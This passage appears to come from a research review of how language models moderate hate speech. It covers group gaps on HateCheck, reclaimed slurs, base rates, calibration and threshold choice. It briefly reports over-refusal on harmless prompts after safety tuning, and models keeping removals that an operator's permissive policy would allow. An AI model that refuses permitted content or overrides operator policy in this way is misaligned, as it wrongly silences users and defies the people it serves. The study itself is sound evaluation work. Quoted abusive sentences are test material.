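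Hy4 also missed sentences about immigrants more often than sentences about the remaining groups, by 2.9 points. The published figures imply that it missed 15 sentences about immigrants and roughly three about the other five groups combined.

The paper's figures contradict its claim that Hy4 missed some sentences about women but flagged the same sentences when they named any other group. Hy4's verdict varied by group on about 34 hateful templates. It missed 30 of these for women and 15 for immigrants, so it must have missed at least 11 for both.

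Sending uncertain verdicts to human reviewers would not close the gap, because the models' confidence in their errors did not differ systematically between groups. MiniMax gave a confidence of at least .9 for 84% of its wrong verdicts.

### The reasons the models gave

Wang and Song then compared each missed sentence about women with versions of the same sentence that the model had flagged. Hy4 did not flag "I really can't stand women like you", explaining that it expressed "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". When the sentence named trans people instead, Hy4 described it as aversion to them "as a group".

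A keyword search found this contrast in 22 of Hy4's 30 missed templates, nine of DeepSeek's 16 and four of GLM's six. In these templates, the model's reason for not flagging a version was that the sentence was personal or did not target a protected group, while its reason for flagging at least one other version mentioned a protected group.

Some of this contrast is unavoidable, because a model that labels a sentence "not hateful" has to give a reason, and the obvious one is that the sentence does not attack a group. The same keywords also appeared in 60% of Hy4's reasons for missing sentences about immigrants, close to the 73% for women. The search is therefore only limited evidence that the models treat hostility to women as especially personal.

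The models also did not apply the stated rule consistently. All four flagged some abuse of individuals that names no group, such as "You are human garbage". If being aimed at an individual made a sentence acceptable, they should not have flagged these. The prompt listed the reason after the label, so the reasons may be justifications for verdicts the models had already given. Wang and Song do not claim that the reasons reveal how the models reached their decisions, but such explanations could still mislead moderators who read them.

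Another possible explanation is that the sentences are not fully equivalent. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to a stranger, while "that trans person" mentions something the speaker could have left out. The second phrase is therefore stronger evidence that the speaker's hostility is about the group.

Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, call such pairs "asymmetric counterfactuals". Their example is "That's so gay" and "That's so straight". Only the first is a common insult. They expected the problem to be rarer in harmless comments and focused their analysis on those.

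An asymmetry of this kind might justify missing some sentences with "that woman" or "women like you", but it cannot justify missing "Women are just so sickening", which is about women in general. HateCheck's annotators also accepted the hateful label for every version of these templates.

### Adding a definition to the prompt

The models might have missed these sentences because nobody had told them that women were a protected group. To check, Wang and Song added HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, and ran the 421 templates again.

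With the definition, the excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4, from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek and from 1.6 to 1.5 for GLM. The changes for Hy4 and DeepSeek were not statistically significant. Wang and Song conclude that the definition left the gap unchanged. That is too strong, because the definition may have reduced the gap considerably, though it did not close it. DeepSeek missed 16 sentences about women without the definition and 9 with it, and the interval for the change in its excess runs from a fall of 4.1 points to a rise of 0.5.

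The definition had a clearer effect on immigrants. It mentions national or ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. Hy4 missed 13 sentences that it had previously flagged, on the grounds that the definition did not list immigrants. A platform that adds a list of protected groups to its prompt may therefore weaken protection for any group the list leaves out.

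### The gap in other models

Wang and Song call the gap structural because it has lasted from the classifiers of 2020 to current language models, but even in 2020 not every classifier had it. Röttger and colleagues had already compared the seven groups on the same 421 templates. One of their classifiers correctly classified 35% of the sentences about women and 69% to 74% of those about each other group. Another did worst on sentences about disabled people. Perspective was right about 80% of the time for every group.

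All four of Wang and Song's models come from Chinese developers, but American models have had similar gaps. *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Combat Online Hate* (Kumarage, Bhattacharjee and Garland, 2024) reports an "error rate" of 47.6% for GPT-3.5 on hate against women. The percentages for the seven groups add up to about 100, so they are probably each group's share of the model's misses. If so, GPT-3.5's overall recall of .98 would mean that it missed roughly 5% to 8% of the hateful sentences about women and about 1% of the rest.

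In *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) tested Meta's Llama Guard 3 on more varied sentences written by GPT-3.5. The larger version had recall of .83 for hate against women and .79 for hate against immigrants, the two groups that Hy4 also missed most. Its recall for hate against Black people, gay people and Muslims was .98 or .99. The sentences differed between groups, so some of the gap may come from their content.

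The problem is common but not inevitable. OpenAI's moderation service flagged every hateful sentence in HateCheck when Willats and colleagues tested it, so its miss rate did not vary by group on these templates.

### False flags and reclaimed slurs

In the full suite, GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. On the 96 harmless templates with identical wording, its excess for Black people was only 3.6 points. Wang and Song conclude that gaps in wrongful flags mostly reflect the benchmark's composition. Eight of GLM's 13 wrongful flags on sentences about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

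HateCheck has 125 harmless sentences about Black people, of which 19 contain a reclaimed n-word. GLM's errors therefore break down as follows:

| Harmless sentences about Black people | Number | Wrongly flagged by GLM | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a reclaimed n-word | 19 | 8 | 42% |
| Without one | 106 | 5 | 4.7% |
| All | 125 | 13 | 10.4% |

The overall false-positive rate depends on the composition of the benchmark, just as a community's rate depends on how often its posts quote abuse. The reclaimed n-word appears in about 15% of these sentences because of how many examples HateCheck's creators wrote. If it appeared in 2%, the false-positive rate would be about 5.5%. The 10.4% is therefore not an estimate of how often GLM would wrongly flag real posts about Black people.

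But the 4.7% is not the true rate either. Reclaimed slurs are unevenly distributed in real speech too, because a community can only reclaim slurs that people have used against it. HateCheck's reclaimed slurs are the n-word, two forms of the f-word, "queer" and "bitch". Sentences that reclaim these words don't have natural versions for all seven groups, so a test that requires identical wording has to exclude them, even though they are the speech GLM was most likely to get wrong. Chance and Chang also found high rates of wrongful flags on such speech in several other systems.

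Wang and Song acknowledge that these flags penalise the way members of a group speak. They distinguish between a model that reacts to a group's name and one that reacts to a word the group has reclaimed. The distinction matters to a developer, because correcting the first problem might not correct the second, but the user's post disappears in both cases.

Nineteen sentences are also too few to estimate the rate precisely. Eight wrongful flags out of 19 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 64%. Eight is still an improvement on Perspective, which flagged all 19 in 2020.

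Wang and Song also attribute the remaining 3.6-point excess to reclaimed slurs, but that cannot be right because none of the 96 templates contains one. The excess amounts to three and a half sentences, and its 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 7.8 points. Across four models and seven groups, one interval that barely excludes zero could easily occur by chance.

### What equal treatment of the seven groups leaves open

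A small excess means that swapping one of the seven groups for another makes little difference. It does not show that naming a group makes no difference, because the comparison leaves out men, white people and straight people. A model that wrongly flagged "I love [GROUP]" for all seven groups would have an excess of zero.

GLM did not have this problem. Its published results imply that it wrongly flagged only 1% or 2% of the harmless template sentences, so group names were not the main reason it flagged text. Older classifiers were much more sensitive to group names. Röttger and colleagues tested one that flagged 79% of neutral statements such as "We are a group of [GROUP]."

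Jin and colleagues also found differences between groups, using 333 HateCheck templates. They subtracted each template's median score from the score for each group's version. Every classifier they tested gave higher scores on average to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to sentences about women and disabled people. The differences were smaller in the larger version of Llama Guard 3 than in the smaller one.

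MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 counterspeech sentences. Perspective flagged 84% of the same sentences in 2020. MiniMax's errors were spread evenly across the groups, so they added little to any group's excess error. Such errors could still fall more heavily on communities that quote more abuse, which excess error would not show. In some cases MiniMax identified the quotation in its reasons but still counted the derogatory words against the sentence, so an instruction to look for quotations might not be enough.

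### Errors that all four models made

All four models got the same 26 sentences wrong. Wang and Song calculate that the number would have been only about three if the models' errors had been independent within each of HateCheck's tests.

Twenty-four of the 26 were abuse of individuals or of targets that HateCheck does not treat as protected. For example, the models labelled "She should be killed" hateful, but HateCheck labels it non-hateful because it does not attack a woman for being a woman. These errors come mostly from different definitions of hate speech, and a platform that bans threats would want to remove the sentence anyway.

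The original prompt did not define hate speech, so nothing in it indicated that HateCheck excludes such abuse. The definition might have corrected some of these errors, but Wang and Song tested it only on the 421 templates that name a group. The result is therefore weak evidence that the models would still apply a broader definition if a platform gave them a narrower one.

### Limits of the templates

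HateCheck's sentences average about nine words and have no conversation around them. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a model lacks a particular weakness, not that it would do well on real posts.

The results may also depend on the exact wording of the templates. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, reworded the templates from earlier bias tests without changing their meaning. Depending on the task, the measured bias fell by as much as 81% or rose by as much as 162%. The same problem could affect HateCheck, which their study did not include.

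Some of HateCheck's templates are also near-copies. Nine of Hy4's 32 misses about women in the full suite were sentences with altered spelling, and Hy4 tended to miss both a sentence and its misspelled version. Wang and Song's confidence intervals treat each template as independent evidence, so they are probably too narrow. Hy4's gap is large enough that a wider interval would probably still exclude zero, but a wider interval for GLM's 1.6-point gap might include it.

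The suite has been public for years, so models may have seen it in training. Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher (2025), in *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions*, suspected that Llama 3 had. Llama 3's average F1 across the hateful and non-hateful classes was .85 without a definition and .77 with HateCheck's own definition. Memorised answers would inflate the four models' balanced accuracy, but they would not easily explain the gap for women, because the published labels are the same for every group.

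Finally, HateCheck doesn't record who wrote a sentence, so the same sentence posted by a Black user and a white user would be a single case. The suite can reveal whether a model treats the groups people write about unequally, but a model could pass every identical-wording test and still wrongly flag Black users more often because of their dialect or the slurs they reclaim.

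## Why language models flag too much of some speech

HateCheck can isolate the effect of a group's name, but a name is only one possible reason for a wrongful flag. A model might also flag posts because of particular words, misidentify the kind of author, apply a broader definition of harm than the policy's, or reproduce biases from its training. Its scores might cluster too closely for any threshold to separate harmful posts from harmless ones. Precision can also be low simply because few posts in the test are harmful.

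Experiments have shown that certain words in a post and the wording of the moderation policy cause wrongful flags. The effect of the base rate follows from arithmetic. The evidence is weaker that models assume the author is from outside the community, or that safety training makes them flag too much.

The pattern to explain is recall well above precision. Both measures divide the true positives by a total, and the totals differ only in which errors they include, so:

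recall > precision whenever false positives outnumber false negatives

### Models that make the opposite error

Some models miss more than they wrongly flag. Muminovic (2025), in *Moderating Harm*, tested three models on 5,080 comments from four YouTube videos that had attracted a lot of abuse. Two annotators had labelled 1,334 of them harmful.

| Model | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate | Wrongful flags | Misses |
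|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | .887 | .841 | 3.8% | 143 | 212 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | .767 | .875 | 9.5% | 354 | 167 |
| Claude 3 Opus | .920 | .720 | 2.2% | 83 | 373 |

Only Gemini showed this pattern. All three models received the same prompt, so the difference must come from the models or the services that run them. The models also mostly made different mistakes, unlike the models on HateCheck. All three wrongly flagged the same 12 comments, more than chance would produce but a small part of even Claude's 83 wrongful flags. Gemini often flagged expressions of concern, such as "please take care of yourself", while Claude's wrongful flags often involved sarcasm. Muminovic did not record which communities the commenters belonged to, so a model that wrongly flagged few comments here could still wrongly flag many from minority communities.

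In *Watch Your Language*, Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023) found a stronger tendency towards misses. They gave GPT-3.5 the rules of 95 Reddit communities and, for each community, asked it to moderate about 500 comments that moderators had removed and 500 that they had left up. The median precision was 83%, but the median recall was only 40% and the median accuracy 64%. Misses made up 87% of errors. But in one community for sexual images, 68% of errors were wrongful flags, often of the sexual content that members had come to share.

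### Few harmful posts

Kumar and colleagues also ran GPT-3.5 on live comments from 62 of the communities, whose moderators removed about 2% of comments on average. Average precision was 6.2%, compared with 83% on the balanced sets.

Average recall also fell, from 43% to 29%, but the false-positive rate hardly changed. The balanced results and the 90% accuracy in the live test both imply a rate of about 9%. With that false-positive rate and the original recall, precision at a 2% base rate would be about 9%. The lower recall accounts for the remaining drop to 6%. Nearly all of the fall in precision therefore came from the lower base rate.

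Hate speech can make up much less than 2% of posts. *NaijaHate* (2024) reports that 0.16% of posts in a representative sample of Nigerian Twitter were hateful, compared with 31% in typical English test sets. At a base rate of 0.16%, Claude's error rates on the YouTube comments would give a precision of about 5% instead of 92%. *HateDay* (2024) used a representative sample of one day on Twitter and also found that hate speech was very rare and that academic tests greatly overestimated how well detectors work.

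Wrong reference labels can also lower measured precision. When two raters reviewed GPT-3.5's errors in Reddit's r/worldnews community, they agreed with the model on 48% of the flags that had been counted as wrong. One of those flagged comments was a plain insult that the moderators had left up. If the same were true in the live test, the moderators would have overlooked about twice as many violations as they removed, and the model's true precision would be far above the measured 6.2%.

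But the base rate can't explain a high false-positive rate, such as GPT-3.5's rate of about 81% on the in-group posts in QueerReclaimLex.

### Particular words

Experiments show that changing a single word in a sentence can change its score. Hartmann and colleagues found that LGBTQ words raised the scores of every service they tested. In QueerReclaimLex, the choice of slur affected the language models' scores more than it affected the annotators' judgements.

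Wrongful flags on ordinary comments fit this explanation. Kumar and colleagues examined 100 comments that GPT-4 had wrongly flagged as toxic and attributed 34 of the errors to profanity, slurs or stereotypes. One was a harmless remark about someone's jean shorts that contained the n-word. GPT-4's stated reason was that the comment used "derogatory racial slurs". The sample can't show how often GPT-4 wrongly flags comments with such words, because it leaves out the harmless ones that GPT-4 didn't flag.

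Factors other than the presence of a slur also affect whether a model flags a post. In QueerReclaimLex, GPT-3.5 flagged far fewer harmless posts when the prompt said that the author belonged to the group the slur targets, even though the slurs stayed the same. Models also differ in how much weight they give a slur, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's moderation service did when scoring praise that contained anti-Black slurs. Most of the models Törnberg tested labeled messages toxic more often after he changed only the messages' grammar.

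### Sensitive groups and topics

A model might also flag a post because of its subject, even if the post contains no abusive words. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Don't Go To Extremes* on three datasets of implicit hate speech: Latent Hatred, SBIC and ToxiGen. They removed posts with profanity and sampled equal numbers of hateful and harmless posts, for a total of 1,200 each from Latent Hatred and SBIC and 260 from ToxiGen.

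The researchers asked three models about each post using five prompt formats. The models answered yes or no, chose between "A: Yes" and "B: No", filled a gap with "hateful" or "neutral", explained the answer, or also named the target. Every prompt included six worked examples. The table gives the range of false-positive rates across the five formats, calculated from the published precision and recall.

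| Model | Latent Hatred | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20–32% | 7–13% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 33–63% | 18–41% | 5–18% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 51–99% | 21–100% | 0–22% |

Llama 2 and Mixtral wrongly flagged many posts from Latent Hatred and SBIC but far fewer from ToxiGen. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to harmless posts in the first two datasets that mention sensitive groups and topics together, such as the news headline "vandals target black women Maryland home". They argue that ToxiGen's harmless posts lack this combination. One mentions Muslims, but only to say that they migrated to the United States in the 19th century.

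The explanation is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it, because the datasets differ in more than their topics. GPT-3.5 caught 63% to 76% of the hateful posts in Latent Hatred, compared with 92% to 97% in ToxiGen. It also wrongly flagged more non-hateful posts in Latent Hatred, so that dataset may be harder overall. A better test would remove "black women" from the headline and see whether GPT-3.5 classified it differently.

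The answer format had a clearer effect. On SBIC, Mixtral flagged every post when the answer was limited to A or B, but only 21% of the harmless ones when the answer also had to name the target. The posts were the same, so the format must have caused the difference. On ToxiGen, the A-or-B format had the opposite effect. Mixtral flagged no harmless posts and caught only 16% of the hateful ones. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the formats produce similar trends within each model, but Mixtral's results do not fit that conclusion.

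All three models are several generations old, so these rates are mainly of historical interest.

### An assumed outsider

Dorn and colleagues proposed that language models treat every author as an outsider. A slur that an in-group member uses affectionately would then look like an attack. Perspective's scores for the n-word fit this account because they were closer to annotators' answers about out-group authors than to their answers about in-group authors. The scores would also fit a system that ignores authorship and scores the n-word high wherever it appears.

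The identity prompts in QueerReclaimLex offer a better test. If a model already assumes an outsider, telling it that an outsider wrote the post should change little. The share of posts that each model flagged can be calculated from the published figures as base rate × recall / precision:

| Model | Out-group labels: no author given | Out-group labels: outsider stated | In-group labels: no author given | In-group labels: insider stated |
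|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 79% | 84% | 59% |
| Llama 2 | 54% | 83% | 73% | 79% |
| Mistral | 33% | 21% | 42% | 21% |

(The two sets of labels cover somewhat different posts, so only neighbouring columns with the same labels are comparable.)

Every model's behaviour changed considerably when the prompt said the author was an outsider. Only GPT-3.5 changed as expected in both conditions, flagging more posts when told the author was an outsider and fewer when told the author was a group member. Llama 2 flagged more posts in both conditions, and Mistral flagged fewer. The increases in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 suggest that neither had fully assumed an outsider when the prompt didn't identify the author. The results count against the idea that models generally assume an outsider by default, though GPT-3.5 may have partly done so.

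Information about the author can also make over-flagging worse. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Racial Cues on MLLMs Judgements*, tested four open models that accept images as well as text. The models were far more likely to label the same utterance "very offensive" when the text attributed it to a Black person. A model should do the opposite with a reclaimed slur, although the test covered offensiveness in general.

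A simpler explanation is that the models lack information and assume nothing about what is missing. When Kumar and colleagues added the comment that a Reddit user was replying to, GPT-3.5 corrected 40% of its wrongful flags but only 6% of its misses. They tested this only on comments the model had got wrong, so they did not measure how many correct verdicts the extra context would have turned into errors.

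### A broader concept of harm

A model may have learned a concept of "toxic" or "hateful" that covers more than the operator's policy. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) showed in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability* that the breadth of a definition changes how much a model flags. They gave nine models definitions taken from other datasets. Two definitions that required an attack on a protected group lowered the share of posts flagged by 7 and 12 percentage points compared with the correct definition. Three of the four broader definitions raised it by 5 to 13 points. The models' average stated confidence stayed between about 85% and 91%, so it did not indicate that the definition was wrong.

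The researchers also asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to classify its posts more accurately (a correlation of .41 after controlling for differences between datasets). This is consistent with models relying on their own concepts of toxicity, but more capable models might be better at both explaining and classifying. Adding definitions or examples corrected only about 35% of the errors that models made without them, and 21% of those made with more than 90% confidence.

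In *Alignment Inertia*, Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026) had two small models classify 500 tweets as "remove" or "allow" without a policy, then gave them a permissive policy that conflicted with their earlier verdicts. The policy was to remove only explicit dehumanisation and to allow slurs used without dehumanising intent. Llama 3.1 8B kept 49% of its earlier removals and Mistral 7B kept 27%. The paper counts all of these retained removals as resistance to the new policy.

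That overstates the problem, because 150 of the tweets carry the label "hate speech", and the paper's own answer key says that the permissive policy should still remove them. The published subgroup figures allow a recount:

| Model | Other tweets removed, no policy | Other tweets removed, permissive policy | Hate speech removed, no policy | Hate speech removed, permissive policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
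| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 20% | 97% | 75% |
| Mistral 7B | 76% | 12% | 99% | 45% |

(The recount assumes that no tweet went from "allow" to "remove" under the permissive policy.)

The policy eliminated most of the removals it was meant to prevent, but Llama still made 31% of them and Mistral 16%. Both models also removed less hate speech under the policy. The size of the change is uncertain because the paper's printed prompt for the first step asks the models to review a "health claim". If the researchers used that wording for tweets, the verdicts without a policy may not reflect how the models ordinarily judge tweets.

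A model's own concept of toxicity can also be narrower than the policy's. Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Jigsaw's broad definition of toxicity. On a balanced set, the model's recall was .84 and its precision .69. Without the definition, recall fell to .13 and precision rose to .85. These figures imply that the false-positive rate fell from about 38% to 2%. The model may have given lower ratings without the definition, in which case a lower threshold would recover some of the recall.

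Broad prompt wording does not fully explain the YouTube results either. The prompt asked about "harmful language" in general, while the annotators counted only bullying, sustained harassment, severe insults and death-related threats. Yet two of the three models, GPT-4.1 and Claude, missed more comments than they wrongly flagged.

### Training data and annotators

Zhou and colleagues showed, by relabelling tweets in African American English, that labels cause wrongful flags in trained classifiers. Language models may learn to make similar errors from their training text and the human ratings used to tune them, but none of the experiments on moderation prompts tested this by changing that data.

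Updating a model can change the mix of errors it makes. Kumar and colleagues ran the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 with the same prompts on the same Reddit comments. Median recall fell from 63% to 40%, while median precision rose from 75% to 83%. The implied false-positive rate fell from about 21% to 8%. Something OpenAI changed must have made the model flag less, but the researchers could not tell what.

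### Safety tuning

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and this safety tuning might also teach them to treat anything that resembles harmful text as harmful. The clearest experiments concern refusals. In *ALIGNBEAM* (2026), when a safety-tuned model's predictions were mixed into those of Llama 3.1 8B as it generated text, refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, rose from 5.6% to 40.0%.

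*Vulnerability Mitigation for Safety-Aligned Language Models via Debiasing* (2025) suggests how safety tuning could contribute to over-flagging. The researchers gave models strings of random text and found that safety tuning had raised the scores of negative words even for these prompts, so the models were more inclined to refuse whatever the prompt contained. A similar inclination to answer "harmful" would make a model flag more posts, as lowering its threshold would.

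But how often a model refuses may not predict how often it flags speech. African American English made refusals less common in Haq and Saldías's test, while it made toxicity labels more common in Törnberg's.

So far, direct comparisons of moderation performance do not support the theory. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) compared safety-tuned models with "uncensored" ones, which have minimal safety tuning. The safety-tuned models detected hate speech more accurately (69.0% against 64.1%). Accuracy counts wrongly flagged speech and missed hate speech together, so it is unclear which kind of error changed. The researchers also warn against attributing the difference to safety tuning alone.

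Other tuned models err in opposite directions. *Two Wrongs, No Right* reports that Zephyr, a model with 7 billion parameters, missed 73% of offensive posts and wrongly flagged only 3% of harmless ones. Mistral's model of the same size wrongly flagged 60% of harmless posts in a hate speech test. Both had been tuned to follow instructions, so such tuning does not always lead to more flags. It is still a hypothesis that safety tuning affects how much a model flags.

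### Bunched scores and overlapping scores

Raising the threshold is a poor way to reduce wrongful flags if most posts receive nearly the same score. Zhang and colleagues checked whether models' confidence scores cluster in this way. They measured confidence in three ways: the percentage given in the model's output, how often its answer stayed the same across repeated runs, and the probability it assigned to the answer.

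They then checked calibration, which is whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right on about 70% of the verdicts it gives with 70% confidence. The usual measure, expected calibration error, is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of verdicts with similar confidence.

Each measure of confidence stayed in a narrow range across datasets, so calibration looked good only when that range happened to match the model's accuracy. On Latent Hatred, for example, Mixtral's probabilities mostly fell between 50% and 70%, close to its accuracy of 61%. A model that is always 61% confident and right 61% of the time has no calibration error, but its confidence can't be used to tell which verdicts are wrong.

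The researchers measured AUC, which here is the chance that a correct verdict has higher confidence than an incorrect one. AUC was .64 to .67 on Latent Hatred and .89 to .96 on ToxiGen when confidence came from the models' probabilities. Mixtral's stated percentages were no better than chance on any dataset. Stated confidence may bunch together partly because the worked examples in the prompt gave percentages of 60, 70 and 90. Llama 2's stated confidence mostly fell between 70% and 80%, near the average of those examples.

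Ratings of harm can also cluster. When Kumar and colleagues asked Gemini Pro to rate the toxicity of comments from 1 to 10, it rated few between 2 and 6, so most thresholds from 2 to 7 had almost the same effect. Raising the threshold from 2 to 7 reduced recall only from .97 to .91 and raised precision only from .55 to .62. Raising it from 8 to 10 cut recall from .86 to .40.

GPT-4's ratings allowed more choice in trading recall for precision. Raising the threshold from 2 to 10 increased precision from .58 to .94 and reduced recall from .95 to .25. But its ratings for toxic and harmless comments still overlapped. At a false-positive rate of about 10%, GPT-4 caught 52% of the toxic comments and Gemini Pro caught 40%. Bunched ratings therefore make wrongful flags harder to correct by changing the threshold, but finer ratings would not remove the overlap, which comes from whatever made the model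 misjudge the comments.

### Experiments that could separate the causes

Several of these causes can produce the same wrongful flag. If a model flags a Black user's friendly use of the n-word, the cause may be the word itself, an assumption that the author is white, or a policy that bans all slurs. Tests that change one factor at a time can miss how these causes combine.

*Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (Davidson, 2025) used a design that can separate the first two. Davidson gave models a hate speech policy and simulated posts in which slurs, user demographics and other details varied independently, then compared the models' verdicts with those of 1,854 people. Larger models came close to human judgement, but biases related to words and demographics remained, particularly in smaller models. In his audit of GPT-4o, *Auditing multimodal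 large language models for context-aware content moderation*, the model took the user's race into account when judging reclaimed slurs.

With this design, researchers can calculate how far the effect of a slur depends on its author. Let *S* be the share of posts that a model flags:

interaction = [*S*(slur, outsider) − *S*(neutral word, outsider)] − [*S*(slur, insider) − *S*(neutral word, insider)]

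The interaction is zero if a model reacts to slurs the same way regardless of the author, and positive if it treats a slur more harshly when an outsider uses it. Adding posts with no stated author would test whether the model treats authors as outsiders by default. If it does, it should treat those posts like an outsider's.

The other causes require different changes:

| Possible cause | What to change | Result that would support it |
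|---|---|---|
| Sensitive topic | The group or topic in a harmless post without slurs | More wrongful flags when the sensitive group or topic is present |
| Broader concept of harm | The policy, from none to one that explicitly allows the disputed speech | Wrongful flags fall, with little loss of recall on speech the policy still bans |
| Annotators' labels | The labels used to tune otherwise identical models | Fewer wrongful flags after community members relabel the data |
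| Safety tuning | Whether otherwise identical models receive safety tuning | More wrongful flags after safety tuning |

Outside researchers can run the first two experiments on any model they can prompt, but the last two require control over training. Casanova and colleagues note that every model they tested had already been tuned, so they could not tell at which stage it had acquired its concept of toxicity. To find out, researchers would need to test versions of the same model from before and after each stage on the same posts.

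## What shifts the balance between the two errors

Most operators cannot retrain a large language model, but they can change its threshold, its prompt or what happens to the posts it flags. Many of these changes reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. Raising the threshold, for example, can only reduce wrongful flags and increase misses. A change improves the system itself only if it reduces both errors, or if it reduces one by more than a threshold change could for the same increase in the other.

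*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared models on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half of them harmful. OLMo 2 7B wrongly flagged 10% of the harmless items and missed 54% of the harmful ones, while Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 85% and missed 8%. Hu concludes that models with fewer wrongful flags tend to miss more harmful items rather than being better overall. OLMo and Llama fit that pattern, but Gemma 2 9B missed as few harmful items as Llama and wrongly flagged only 27% of the harmless ones. On these items, replacing Llama with Gemma would reduce wrongful flags without missing more harmful content, which replacing it with OLMo would not do.

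### Choosing a threshold

If a system returns a score, the best threshold depends on what each error costs. Let *p* be the probability that a post is harmful, *c*FP the cost of a wrongful flag and *c*FN the cost of a miss. Flagging the post has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *c*FP, and leaving it up has an expected cost of *p* × *c*FN. Flagging is cheaper when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

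*p* > *c*FP / (*c*FP + *c*FN)

If a miss is four times as harmful as a wrongful flag, the flagging threshold is 1 / (1 + 4), or .2; if the reverse is true, it is .8.

Suppose a model scores 800 posts at .05, 100 at .30, 50 at .60 and 50 at .90. The scores are calibrated, so 5% of the posts scored .05 are harmful, 30% of those scored .30, and so on, which makes 145 harmful posts out of 1,000.

| Threshold | Wrongful flags | Misses | Total cost if a miss costs 4 and a wrongful flag 1 | Total cost if a miss costs 1 and a wrongful flag 4 |
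|---|---|---|---|---|
| .2 | 95 | 40 | 255 | 420 |
| .5 | 25 | 70 | 305 | 170 |
| .8 | 5 | 100 | 405 | 120 |

The rule works only if the scores are calibrated on the posts the platform actually receives. Scores calibrated on a test set where half the posts are harmful will be far too high for a feed where abuse is rare. Good calibration on average can also hide poor calibration for one community. Suppose 90% of all posts that score .9 are harmful, but only 30% of those from a community that reclaims slurs. A threshold of .8 will still flag all of that community's posts that score .9, most of which are harmless.

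Hu found that all six general-purpose models in the benchmark were overconfident. Temperature scaling, a standard correction, divides the log-odds of each score by a constant fitted on labelled examples. With a constant of 3, a score of .95 becomes .73 and drops below a threshold of .8. The method cut the models' calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6. This makes a threshold easier to choose, but it doesn't help separate harmful posts from harmless ones, because the posts stay in the same order when ranked by score.

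Researchers often choose the threshold that gives the highest F1, which sets how bad a miss is relative to a wrongful flag without anyone discussing it. F1 equals 2TP divided by the number of flagged posts plus the number of harmful ones, where TP is the number of harmful posts flagged. Flagging one more post, with probability *p* of being harmful, adds 2*p* to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator, so it raises F1 only if *p* is more than half the current F1. A system whose best F1 is .50 therefore gets a threshold of .25, as if a miss were three times as bad as a wrongful flag. A system with a higher best F1 gets a higher threshold, even though each error does the same harm to people as before.

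### Recognising reclaimed slurs in three languages

MultiPRIDE was a competition at EVALITA 2026, an Italian evaluation campaign for language technology. Nineteen teams built systems to decide whether a post used an LGBTQ-related term in a reclaimed way. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes the data and the results. The table summarises the results for systems that saw only the text.

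| Language | Posts | Reclaimed | Annotators' alpha | Best macro F1 | Organisers' trained baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1,811 | 19% | .60 | .90 | .87 |
| Spanish | 1,461 | 15% | .30 | .78 | .70 |
| English | 1,711 | 9% | .16 | .64 | .58 |

Macro F1 averages the F1 for reclaimed posts and the F1 for all others. Because reclaimed posts are rare, a rule that never labelled a post as reclaimed would still score between .45 and .48.

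Five annotators labelled each post, and the majority decided the label. The reliability of such a panel, estimated with the Spearman-Brown formula, would be about .88 for Italian, .68 for Spanish and .48 for English. The languages rank in the same order by best score. Some English labels look doubtful. One post is labelled reclaimed although its author says they use "tranny" only when working on their cars. Italian may also have been easier because some word forms indicated the label. "Forcio", "forci" and "forcia" appeared 61 times in the test posts, always reclaimed.

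The "not reclaimed" category includes neutral uses as well as abuse. In the Italian test posts, "trans" was reclaimed five times and not reclaimed 451 times. A platform that removed every post the systems labelled "not reclaimed" would therefore remove ordinary mentions of trans people. For the same reason, the systems' scores do not measure error rates for harmful speech.

Most teams trained small models on the competition's posts. The team Avahi instead prompted Claude Haiku 4.5 and added information about reclaimed terms to the prompt. The next table compares it with a leading trained system in each language, using counts calculated from the published precision and recall. (The runner-up in English also used a large language model, so the table gives the third-placed system.)

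| Language | System | Reclaimed posts recognised | Other posts mistaken for reclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Ghavidel-Rajabi, trained | 110 of 139 | 15 of 586 |
| Italian | Avahi, prompted | 96 of 139 | 54 of 586 |
| Spanish | The Hate Busters, trained | 52 of 88 | 28 of 497 |
| Spanish | Avahi, prompted | 80 of 88 | 116 of 497 |
| English | NamDang, trained | 18 of 59 | 35 of 626 |
| English | Avahi, prompted | 22 of 59 | 45 of 626 |

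In Italian, the trained system made fewer errors of both kinds. In Spanish, if a platform exempted every post labelled reclaimed, Avahi's system would protect 28 more reclaimed posts than The Hate Busters' system, but it would also exempt 88 more posts that were not reclaimed, some of them abusive. Avahi won in English, but its system still recognised fewer than two in five reclaimed posts.

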